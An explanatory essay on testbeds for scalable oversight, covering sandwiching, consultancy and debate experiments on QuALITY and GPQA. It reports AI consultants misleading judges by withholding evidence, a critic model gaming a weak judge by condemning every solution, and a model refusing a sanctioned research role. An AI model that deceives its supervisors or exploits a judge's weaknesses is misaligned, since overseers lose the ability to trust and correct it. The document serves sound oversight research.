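# Saturated expert question sets and the loss of testbeds for scalable oversight

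## How oversight of a more capable model is tested

Scalable oversight refers to methods of reliably supervising an AI system on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor. Researchers score these methods on testbeds, which consist of a set of tasks, participants and an answer key. One well-known source of tasks is GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions that its makers called "Google-proof". Good sources have become scarce. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that most of the benchmarks surveyed for its oversight experiment either had unreliable answer keys or were saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the questions no longer separate them.

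The usual way to turn a language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could say whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful; the ratings would not reveal this.

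To test a method for overseeing a more capable AI, an experimenter needs questions that the supervisors cannot answer but somebody else can. Supervisors who already know the answer do not need the method, and if nobody knows it, nobody can tell whether the answer they got from the AI by using the method is right. Michael (2024), in the conference talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes this second difficulty as wanting to measure improvement on tasks where people do not know what improvement would consist of.

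### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such oversight, called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a research programme with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires, but nobody can rely on it to use that knowledge properly. The experts could supervise the model unaided, but they don't take part in most of the experiment.

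Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether a group of people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. Everyone may be in the same position with later systems, but in this case doctors can find the mistakes afterwards.

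Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get the model to perform the task well, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this process with revised oversight strategies. It ends with a judgment of whether any strategy of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The aim is a method that non-experts could apply correctly the first time, without experts to correct them.

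This is expensive, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways in their experiment, and most later work has kept both changes. First, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. They considered this a small loss, because people who can reliably get good answers from a model in conversation have already solved much of the problem and could use those answers as training data. Second, they replaced the live experts with an answer key by using multiple-choice questions with recorded answers. This loses more, because a key can be used to mark answers right or wrong, but not to measure how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision or to detect bad questions.

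Michael argues that if a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence it would also lift experts beyond their own level, but even complete success would not prove this. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) name as a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments at all. No experiment with present-day experts at the top of the sandwich can settle that.

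### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

In an invented test question, a chemist treats one of the two mirror-image forms of 2-bromopropanoic acid with dilute base and silver oxide, and a hydroxyl group replaces the bromine. The task is to determine whether the product keeps the spatial arrangement of the starting material or has the inverted one.

The answer in the key is "keeps", because the molecule is inverted twice and the two inversions cancel. The molecule's own acid group first pushes the bromine out from behind and forms a small strained ring, then a hydroxyl group from the solution opens the ring from behind. "Inverted" is the tempting answer because students learn that in substitutions of this sort the incoming group attacks from the side opposite the bromine and turns the molecule inside out, like an umbrella in the wind.

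The judge is the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two options and picks one without help. A judge who only half-remembers a key detail may pick the wrong one. Any oversight method should do better than this baseline.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend, so half the time it argues for the wrong one. A consultant told to defend "inverted" can cite the rule about attack from behind, which is a real rule found in every textbook. If the judge asks what the silver is for, the consultant can truthfully reply that it helps the bromine leave, without mentioning the ring. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive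 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, saw the same pattern when they read through failed consultancies about short stories. The judge asks for contrary evidence, gets none, and cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which one human judges a persuasive system and has no reason to trust what it says. A coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, which usefully means that a judge who believes every consultant scores 50% on average.

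Debate adds an opponent for the model being judged. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides who won. Most later experiments give the two debaters opposite answers. In the chemistry case, one debater cites the rule about attack from behind. The other replies that the acid group attacks first and forms a ring, so the rule applies twice. The first debater must then deny that the ring forms or lose, so the judge only has to assess that narrow claim. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter.

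They also offer an analogy from complexity theory for why a weak judge might be able to settle hard questions. Let *H* be a judge that can run only quick checks, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question *q*. Alone, the judge computes $H(q)$ and can settle only easy questions. With one advocate who supplies a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ (some evidence passes the check), which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent who may answer with any *y* extends this to questions of the form $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ (some evidence survives every objection). If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which many computer scientists believe to be far larger than NP. The result assumes optimal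 play. Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged, whereas both they and Khan and colleagues prompted existing models to act as debaters.

Consultants and debaters can have assigned or open roles. In assigned roles, as above, the experimenter tells each one which answer to defend. In open roles, each defends the answer it prefers. A judge who trusts an open consultant will be right if the consultant knows about the ring and so argues for "keeps", but wrong if it knows only the umbrella rule and so argues for "inverted". In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater, the protagonist, defends whatever the model answers when asked directly, and the antagonist has to defend the other option. Elasky and colleagues go further and let a critic decide whether to agree with the proposed answer.

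The choice between assigned and open consultancy as a baseline affects how much a win for debate shows. Consultancy with assigned roles is probably easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own results, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design and real assistants are not. Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy*, which proposed the open version, finds that the assigned version does better only when the judge cannot tell good justifications from bad or prefers the bad ones. In that situation, an open consultant that wants to mislead the judge will always succeed, while random assignment still yields the right answer half the time. But a judge who knew this could do equally well by guessing at random without a consultant.

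Assigned roles still have an advantage. Bowman and colleagues liked that debate pressures even a normally helpful model to mislead competently, since supervisors most need practice against this behaviour. If debate beats assigned consultancy, that supports the claim that an opponent helps against a liar, but it is much weaker evidence about whether debate beats asking an ordinary assistant.

### What a testbed must supply

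A testbed for any of these methods has to meet four conditions. The judge must be unable to solve the task, even with a search engine; the model must outperform the judge on it; the model must still give some wrong answers, or it must be possible to make it argue for them; and the answer key must be reliable.

Khan and colleagues observe that a judge who knows enough can ignore the debate and answer the question, in which case the score measures the judge's own knowledge. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants from the results for this reason, because they did too well without help. Questions should also be hard for a judge with a search engine, since real supervisors will have one. The bromopropanoic acid question is a poor test item by that standard, because it appears in organic chemistry textbooks and a patient judge would find it.

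The model's advantage over the judge can come from greater ability, or the experimenter can create it by showing a text only to the model. The second method is much easier. Kenton and colleagues object that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. They conclude that the gap in an experiment should ideally come from differences in capability, which is the argument for using expert questions.

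An oversight experiment needs a model that makes mistakes. If the model is always right, a gullible judge scores as well as a careful one. With open roles, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, the only mistakes are its own. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the questions that involved neither a hidden text nor an image, so only about one in six of them tested whether the judge could catch an error. The questions it got wrong were probably also harder than average. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges did worse on them than on errors that the experimenters had assigned.

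Assigning a model to argue for wrong answers can supply as many errors as a test needs, but only if the model defends them, and often it does not. Khan and colleagues found that models given this task frequently conceded, which they attributed to RLHF rewarding honesty. On question sets such as the exam collection MMLU, changing the prompt did not fix this. A consultant assigned the answer "inverted" might volunteer that the acid group reacts first. Khan and colleagues note that if this happened every time, the judge would score 100% but the protocol would still be useless.

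The answer key is used in place of expert judgment, so errors in it distort the result. If the key wrongly listed "inverted" as the answer to the chemistry question, a debate that led the judge to the truth would count as a failure, and a consultant who fooled the judge would count as a success. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions on which every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the recorded answer and rated it unambiguous. That is cheap for short stories, but for graduate chemistry it means paying several chemists, and fewer people can vouch for the answers to harder questions.

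### The share of the gap closed

To compare methods across testbeds, researchers ask how far assistance moves the judge from unaided performance towards expert performance:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{unaided}}{\text{expert} - \text{unaided}}$$

If non-chemists score 55% alone and 75% after reading debates, and chemists score 95%, debate has closed 20 points of the 40-point gap, a share of 0.5. A share of 0 means the assistance did not change the judges' score, and a negative share means it lowered their score.

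The share becomes unreliable when the gap in its denominator is small. On 100 independent questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. With a gap of 40 points, this produces an uncertainty of roughly 0.11 in the share, which is tolerable. With a gap of 5 points, the uncertainty is 0.87, which makes the share almost meaningless even if the other two scores are known exactly.

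Khan and colleagues took the formula from Burns and colleagues, who call it the "performance gap recovered" and use it without any human judges. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on the error-prone labels of a weak one and ask how much of the strong model's ability comes through:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

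The ceiling here is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct labels, so it can rise as models improve, while the experts' ability in a sandwiching experiment stays fixed. Measuring this ceiling still requires correct labels, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have them for tasks beyond human evaluation.

Both measures break down when the baseline score reaches the score it is meant to approach. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), for example, the supposedly weak model scored 89.4% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and the strong model, trained on correct labels, scored 89.1%, so the table has a dash in place of the recovered gap. Sandwiching has another problem when the model outperforms the experts but the judge still trails them, because a judge who copies every answer from an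 open consultant then closes more than the whole gap without supervising anything.

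## 2022 and 2023: exam questions and hidden passages stand in for expertise

When Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, nobody had written questions for the purpose, so they used two existing sets. MMLU consists largely of multiple-choice questions from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and students in professions such as law. A layperson lacks the knowledge to answer many of them. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long, most of them science fiction stories. Any fluent reader can answer these after 15 to 30 minutes with the text, so Bowman and colleagues made them hard by allowing participants only five minutes.

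### People working with an unreliable assistant

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model, trained by RLHF to be helpful in conversation. For each task, five paid participants answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then 100 different ones without it or any other resource. They could ask it anything. They could also clear the conversation and start again, which was useful because the assistant seldom contradicted its earlier mistakes.

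The participants became fairly good at cross-examining the assistant. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on single facts, but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it separately whether each answer option was true or false, wiped its memory between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

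| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimate) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

The assistant did best when it wrote out 20 separate lines of reasoning for each question and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked one to base the answer on. A participant who copied those answers would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. Participants working with the assistant closed more of the gap than that, so they were adding something of their own.

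These shares are rough because they depend on the expert score used for comparison. The 90.0% for experts on MMLU was only a hypothesis. If real experts scored 80%, participants would have closed 80% of the gap instead of 55%. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured, but on groups of three readers who had no time limit and decided by majority vote. Pooling the participants' answers too, weighted by their confidence, makes the comparison fairer. Their score then rises from 50.0% without the assistant to 86.0% with it, which closes 83% of the gap.

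On MMLU, four laypeople voting without help scored 66.0%, about the same as the assistant's best result, so the assistant, which was meant to fall between laypeople and experts, was hardly above the laypeople. The researchers also lowered the unaided averages by excluding two participants who had scored 84% and 89% without help. With them, the averages would have been about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues admit that excluding such people makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help.

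They did not think chatting with a model was a good enough way to oversee stronger ones. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which removed the hardest part of real oversight, deciding without an answer key when a method has become reliable. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task, and it may have contained information that it would not produce when simply asked.

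Participants were also sometimes confident in wrong answers. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the pooled answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. In one transcript, a participant asks about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles and gets two different accounts, with no way to check either. The assistant first reports that groups with a democratic leader did the most work. After a reset, it reports that a "participative" style beat both the authoritarian and the democratic one.

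### A story the judge cannot read

Most of the debate experiments that followed used QuALITY, because its answer key was easy to verify. To build the dataset, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read the texts in full and write questions about them. Five annotators then tried each question with 45 seconds' access to the text, enough to search for a phrase, while three or five others read all of it first. The hard subset contains the 3,360 of 6,737 questions that most of the time-limited annotators got wrong. New readers without a time limit agreed with the key on 89.1% of the hard questions. Pang and colleagues considered the process slow and expensive at $9.10 a question, but it required careful reading rather than specialist knowledge.

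The first debates on these questions did not help judges answer them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They always had the text. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

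Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, judges' accuracy was 63–70% with the text alone, 72–74% with quotations added and 68–72% with both quotations and arguments. Adding quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments as well brought no further gain. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had decided to ignore the arguments because they found them misleading.

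The two writers on a question had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a bad argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with only quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges now gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. Poor writing probably doesn't explain these results, since team members who read the stories rated both arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average.

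In both studies the judges could look at the text themselves and were right about 70% of the time with little or no help. Michael and colleagues took the text away. In this hidden-passage design, the debaters have read the story and the judge sees only what they choose to quote. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was verbatim. The judge could ask questions, and after each round either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

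$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ended at 90% after continuing twice scored −0.25. One who declared even odds at the start scored −1.

Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions: 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, and 163 sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, played the debaters or the consultant.

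Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). They had almost always started near even odds, and the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Debate closed 80% of the gap between even odds and that maximum, and consultancy closed 56%. Debates were also shorter, with an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average consultancy judge scored −1.24, which is worse than the score for declaring even odds.

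This evidence is decent but not strong. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June, after debates had been running for months, so the two conditions differed in their mix of people and in how much practice those people had. After a correction for who was judging, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

Debate had no benefit over consultancy with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, largely because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When consultants defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% of the time if it was GPT-4. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

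Michael and colleagues suggest that they found a benefit where the earlier studies had not because debates could go on until the judge was satisfied, judges could ask questions, and judges had no text to skim. Their study also compared debate with a consultant who was lying half the time, whereas Parrish and colleagues had compared it with quotations alone.

### AI debaters

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from judges, and they made the AI debaters more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

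The researchers chose 21 human judges from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In 953 test judgments, they were right about 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language models acting as judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so for model judges debate closed about 62% of the gap and consultancy 13%. The share is less certain for human judges because Khan and colleagues did not measure how well human readers did on their questions. Khan and colleagues used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had found on the hard subset as a lower bound, since they had kept only questions that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap if human readers would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%.

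Khan and colleagues also found that as the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. Debate judges improved because arguments for the right answer got better by more than arguments for the wrong one. This trend matters more for oversight than accuracy at any one level of skill, since future systems will presumably be more persuasive. But RLHF had already made all the models good at defending true answers, so making them more persuasive may have helped the dishonest consultants most because they had the most room to improve.

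The human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, which weakens one of the three explanations Michael and colleagues had offered.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went a step further and trained the debater. They used a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and as judge a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from the two previous studies. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers let the debate run on from each to its end and took the judge's average final confidence in that side as the speech's reward, *r*. They then trained the model to prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

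$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0) - r(y_1)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With γ = 7, the value they used for debate, a speech that left the judge 70% confident should have a 67% chance of being preferred to one that left the judge 60% confident. The debater's training never used the answer key.

On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version from the start of training. Training a consultant the same way brought no improvement. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself.

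Arnesen and colleagues then tested which part of debate was helping. With an ordinary consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches side by side gave 75%, and a real debate gave 77%. So 7 of the 9 points between consultancy and debate appeared without either side replying to the other. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, also did as well as two-round debates.

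| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | not reported | 68% | 77% |

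Refutation did very little in this experiment, which is awkward for the theory because Irving and colleagues had based debate on the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the small model was bad at refutation or the judge made no use of it. Debate helped mostly by showing the judge the best evidence for both answers, which fits the 2022 finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped judges but arguments did not.

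### What a hidden passage can stand for

A hidden passage remains useful as a testbed when models improve. In 2021 the best model that Pang and colleagues tried answered 55.4% of QuALITY questions correctly when given the text. By 2024 a model could read the stories about as well as a person, but the experiments still worked because the researchers hid the text from the judge and told some debaters to defend wrong answers. The main risk was that an AI judge might have seen the stories in training, since they are in the public domain. Model judges scored 48% without help, slightly below chance, which suggests that this was not yet happening.

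But the judge in these experiments lacks only information. A person who has not read a story about a space pirate can still understand every sentence a debater quotes from it and tell whether it supports the claim. In the bromopropanoic acid question, however, a debater could quote the textbook rule about attack from behind word for word, and a judge who had never studied chemistry would still not know whether it applied once or twice. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning. They also mention expertise that comes from seeing thousands of cases, which an expert may be unable to put into words.

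Verified quotations made the judge's work even easier. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would never have found out. In science, a debater can cite a paper, but for much of a model's knowledge there is no passage to cite.

The judges also had no prior opinion about each story, which is rarely the case with important questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges held prior beliefs about the factual claims in dispute, and debate still beat consultancy by 10% overall.

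The useful length of such a debate is also limited, because each quotation shows the judge more of the story. Two debaters could together quote 500 characters per round, and the average story had 27,700, so the judge could have read all of it after about 55 rounds. Actual debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and Michael and colleagues had added the penalty for continuing partly to keep that share low. Still, the limit meant that nobody could use these questions to find out what a long and thorough debate can achieve.

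Bowman, who had worked on nearly all of these experiments, made this objection in a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Bowman added that judges had to stay off the internet because the stories are freely available there, and did not expect much more progress on QuALITY. Judges had needed several months of practice and discussion to reach 84% accuracy, and they had still confidently chosen the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases.

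Bowman wanted to test debate with clever, careful judges who could search the web and might spend many hours on a question, but would still need the debaters. Bowman wrote "We'll need a harder benchmark" on one slide and presented GPQA on the next ones. GPQA had come out a few weeks earlier, and its lead author, David Rein, had also worked on the human debates. Researchers could not use it for AI debates straight away because 2023 models were not good enough at the questions. GPT-4 with a search engine got 39% right.

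## 2023 and 2024: GPQA is built and debate is tried on it

Six people worked on each GPQA question. An expert with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the question, four answer options and an explanation of the correct one. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer the question, as did three people trained in a different science, who could use Google. The writer could revise the question after the first expert's attempt, but not after the second's.

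Rein, who led the work at New York University (NYU), wrote in a post on an NYU site that it cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. By Rein's rough breakdown, it took 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert to check it and 20 minutes for each non-expert to attempt it. Across everyone involved, that makes two hours, or about $200, per question, compared with $9.10 for a QuALITY question.

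Half of those two hours went to attempts by non-experts, most of which failed. A testbed for oversight needs this step, unlike an ordinary exam, because the only way to establish that judges with a search engine can't solve the task is to let capable people try. Rein's team offered the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers. The non-experts spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, well beyond the 20 in the breakdown, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

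In the slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman explains that the questions generally combine difficult concepts with tradecraft that people in the field don't usually write down. This is partly why searching helped so little.

GPQA used two expert validators to check its answer key. If a second chemist works through a question and arrives at the writer's answer, the question probably has one correct answer and the writer probably recorded it. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct, and some mistakes got through, but most question sets this difficult have weaker checks.

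The questions were also hard enough to ensure that models would make many mistakes for judges to catch. The remaining condition was that the model must outperform the judge, which Rein's team could not bring about because it depended on models that did not exist yet.

### Which human scores belong to which set

GPQA comes in three sizes. The extended set contains all 546 questions written. The main set has 448 and leaves out questions that the validators' answers suggested were flawed or too easy. GPQA Diamond has 198. For each Diamond question, either both experts chose the recorded answer, or one chose it and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

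The best-known figures for expert performance, 65% and 74%, come from the extended set. Expert validators chose the recorded answer 65% of the time. Rein's team then read all their comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had described how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as agreement gives 74%. The other 26% is a mixture, in unknown proportions, of bad questions and good questions that the experts got wrong without saying so.

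Neither figure measures how well experts do on Diamond. The validators agree with the key there almost by definition, because their agreement was used to select the questions. The non-experts score low because their wrong answers were also used to select them. Some questions will have qualified because three non-experts happened to guess badly, so a new group should do somewhat better on them. To calculate the share of the gap closed on Diamond, an experimenter therefore has to measure both expert and non-expert accuracy again with new people.

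### Waiting for better models

With search, GPT-4 scored 39%, only five points above the non-experts. A non-expert who copied all of its answers would have closed about a sixth of the gap to the experts' 65%, or an eighth of the gap to 74%. Bowman and colleagues had a similar problem in 2022, when their assistant scored barely higher on MMLU than laypeople voting together.

Debate suffers more from this than other methods do. Suppose an experimenter assigns the answer "keeps" in the bromopropanoic acid question to a model that hasn't learned about the ring. The model has the right answer but can't explain why it is right, so it has to make up a reason. Its opponent does too, so the judge has to compare two invented reasons. A debate can only reveal the truth if at least one debater knows it, which is why Bowman concludes on one of his slides that full demonstrations on GPQA "will need to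 wait for better LLMs".

### Debates with no text to quote

Soon after, in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind included GPQA in a large experiment on debate. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. They sorted the tasks by what gave the debaters their advantage.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
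| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with the writer's explanation | The text |
| Closed | GPQA; MMLU; TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | Ability |
| Images | MMMU (university-level questions with pictures) | Ability |

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two versions. In the closed version, the debaters and the judge saw only the question. In the hidden-text version, the debaters could also read and quote the explanation of the correct answer, so the judge might see the relevant steps in an expert's own words. This made the questions much easier, as they acknowledge, but let them compare the two types of task on the same material.

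They reduced every question to two options, the correct one and a wrong one picked at random. If people know some of the GPQA answers and guess the rest, the non-expert score of 34% with four options corresponds to 56% with two, and the expert score of 74% corresponds to 83%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 27. Picking the wrong option at random also leaves out the most tempting of the three wrong options in about two questions in three.

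Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing, and the model picked the most persuasive of four drafts. For every question, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and the judge could ask it questions. The judges were also language models: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

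Debate beat assigned consultancy on the closed tasks, which researchers had previously shown only on QuALITY. It compared much less favorably with a judge who answered the question alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden text | Debate compared with no help, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
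| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues set aside the top and bottom rows for closed tasks because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to make use of a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, had no stronger model to learn from. The two judges in the middle rows resemble a supervisor of a more capable system, and for them the benefit of debate was small or absent. Only one of their two results was significant, and only barely, so they are weak evidence that debate helps.

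These comparisons pool all five closed tasks, and GPQA supplied only a fifth of the questions. An effect of a few points would have been hard to detect on GPQA alone, because a score near 50% on 128 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

Even on the tasks that normally hid the text from the judges, they did best when they were allowed to read it. Debate conveyed only part of what a weak model could have found by reading the text.

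Debate looked better when the models could choose their own side. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they followed the model's choice less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when the model was right but much more likely to notice when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on the closed tasks was about equal for the strongest judge, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. For training, though, catching errors probably matters more than the overall score reflects, because a judge who accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones will reward the model for its mistakes.

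### Why debate did not beat the unaided judge

In October 2024, Michael called the DeepMind results on GPQA and MMLU "a little bit disappointing" and concluded from these and earlier studies that models were not yet very good at judging or debating. Michael expected debate to need a great deal of human feedback and the kind of investment that companies had already put into RLHF.

There is good evidence that the judges were too weak. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5, their best judge, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. They suspect that fine-tuning is partly responsible, since developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments, and they suggest training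 models to judge debates.

Models trained against a weak judge can also learn to exploit it. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a training run on competition mathematics in which one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solution. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The proposed solutions still became more accurate during training.

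Using a stronger model as the judge creates a different problem, because it may already know the answer. In that mathematics experiment, a judge as strong as the debaters could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and the difference between debate and consultancy largely disappeared. A person can follow an argument well while knowing little about the subject, like a physicist listening to two chemists. Language models that can do this are harder to find, which is a strong reason to use human judges on GPQA.

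The debaters may also have been part of the problem. Rein had just seen how badly models of that generation argued for falsehoods. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024), five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce, using a search engine and either two AI debaters or one consultant. Using less expert judges, rather than more capable models, created the large expertise gap that GPQA was meant to provide.

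In the first pilot, with GPT-4-Turbo and fairly easy code, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In one consultancy, the function counted the sentences in a text that began with "I". It should return 0 for "Hello world", but the consultant had to defend 1. It claimed that the greeting met the condition through an abstract, conceptual logic, and the judge did not believe it. For the second pilot, Rein's team switched to harder code and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. The judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies, and the honest debaters were now also making too many mistakes.

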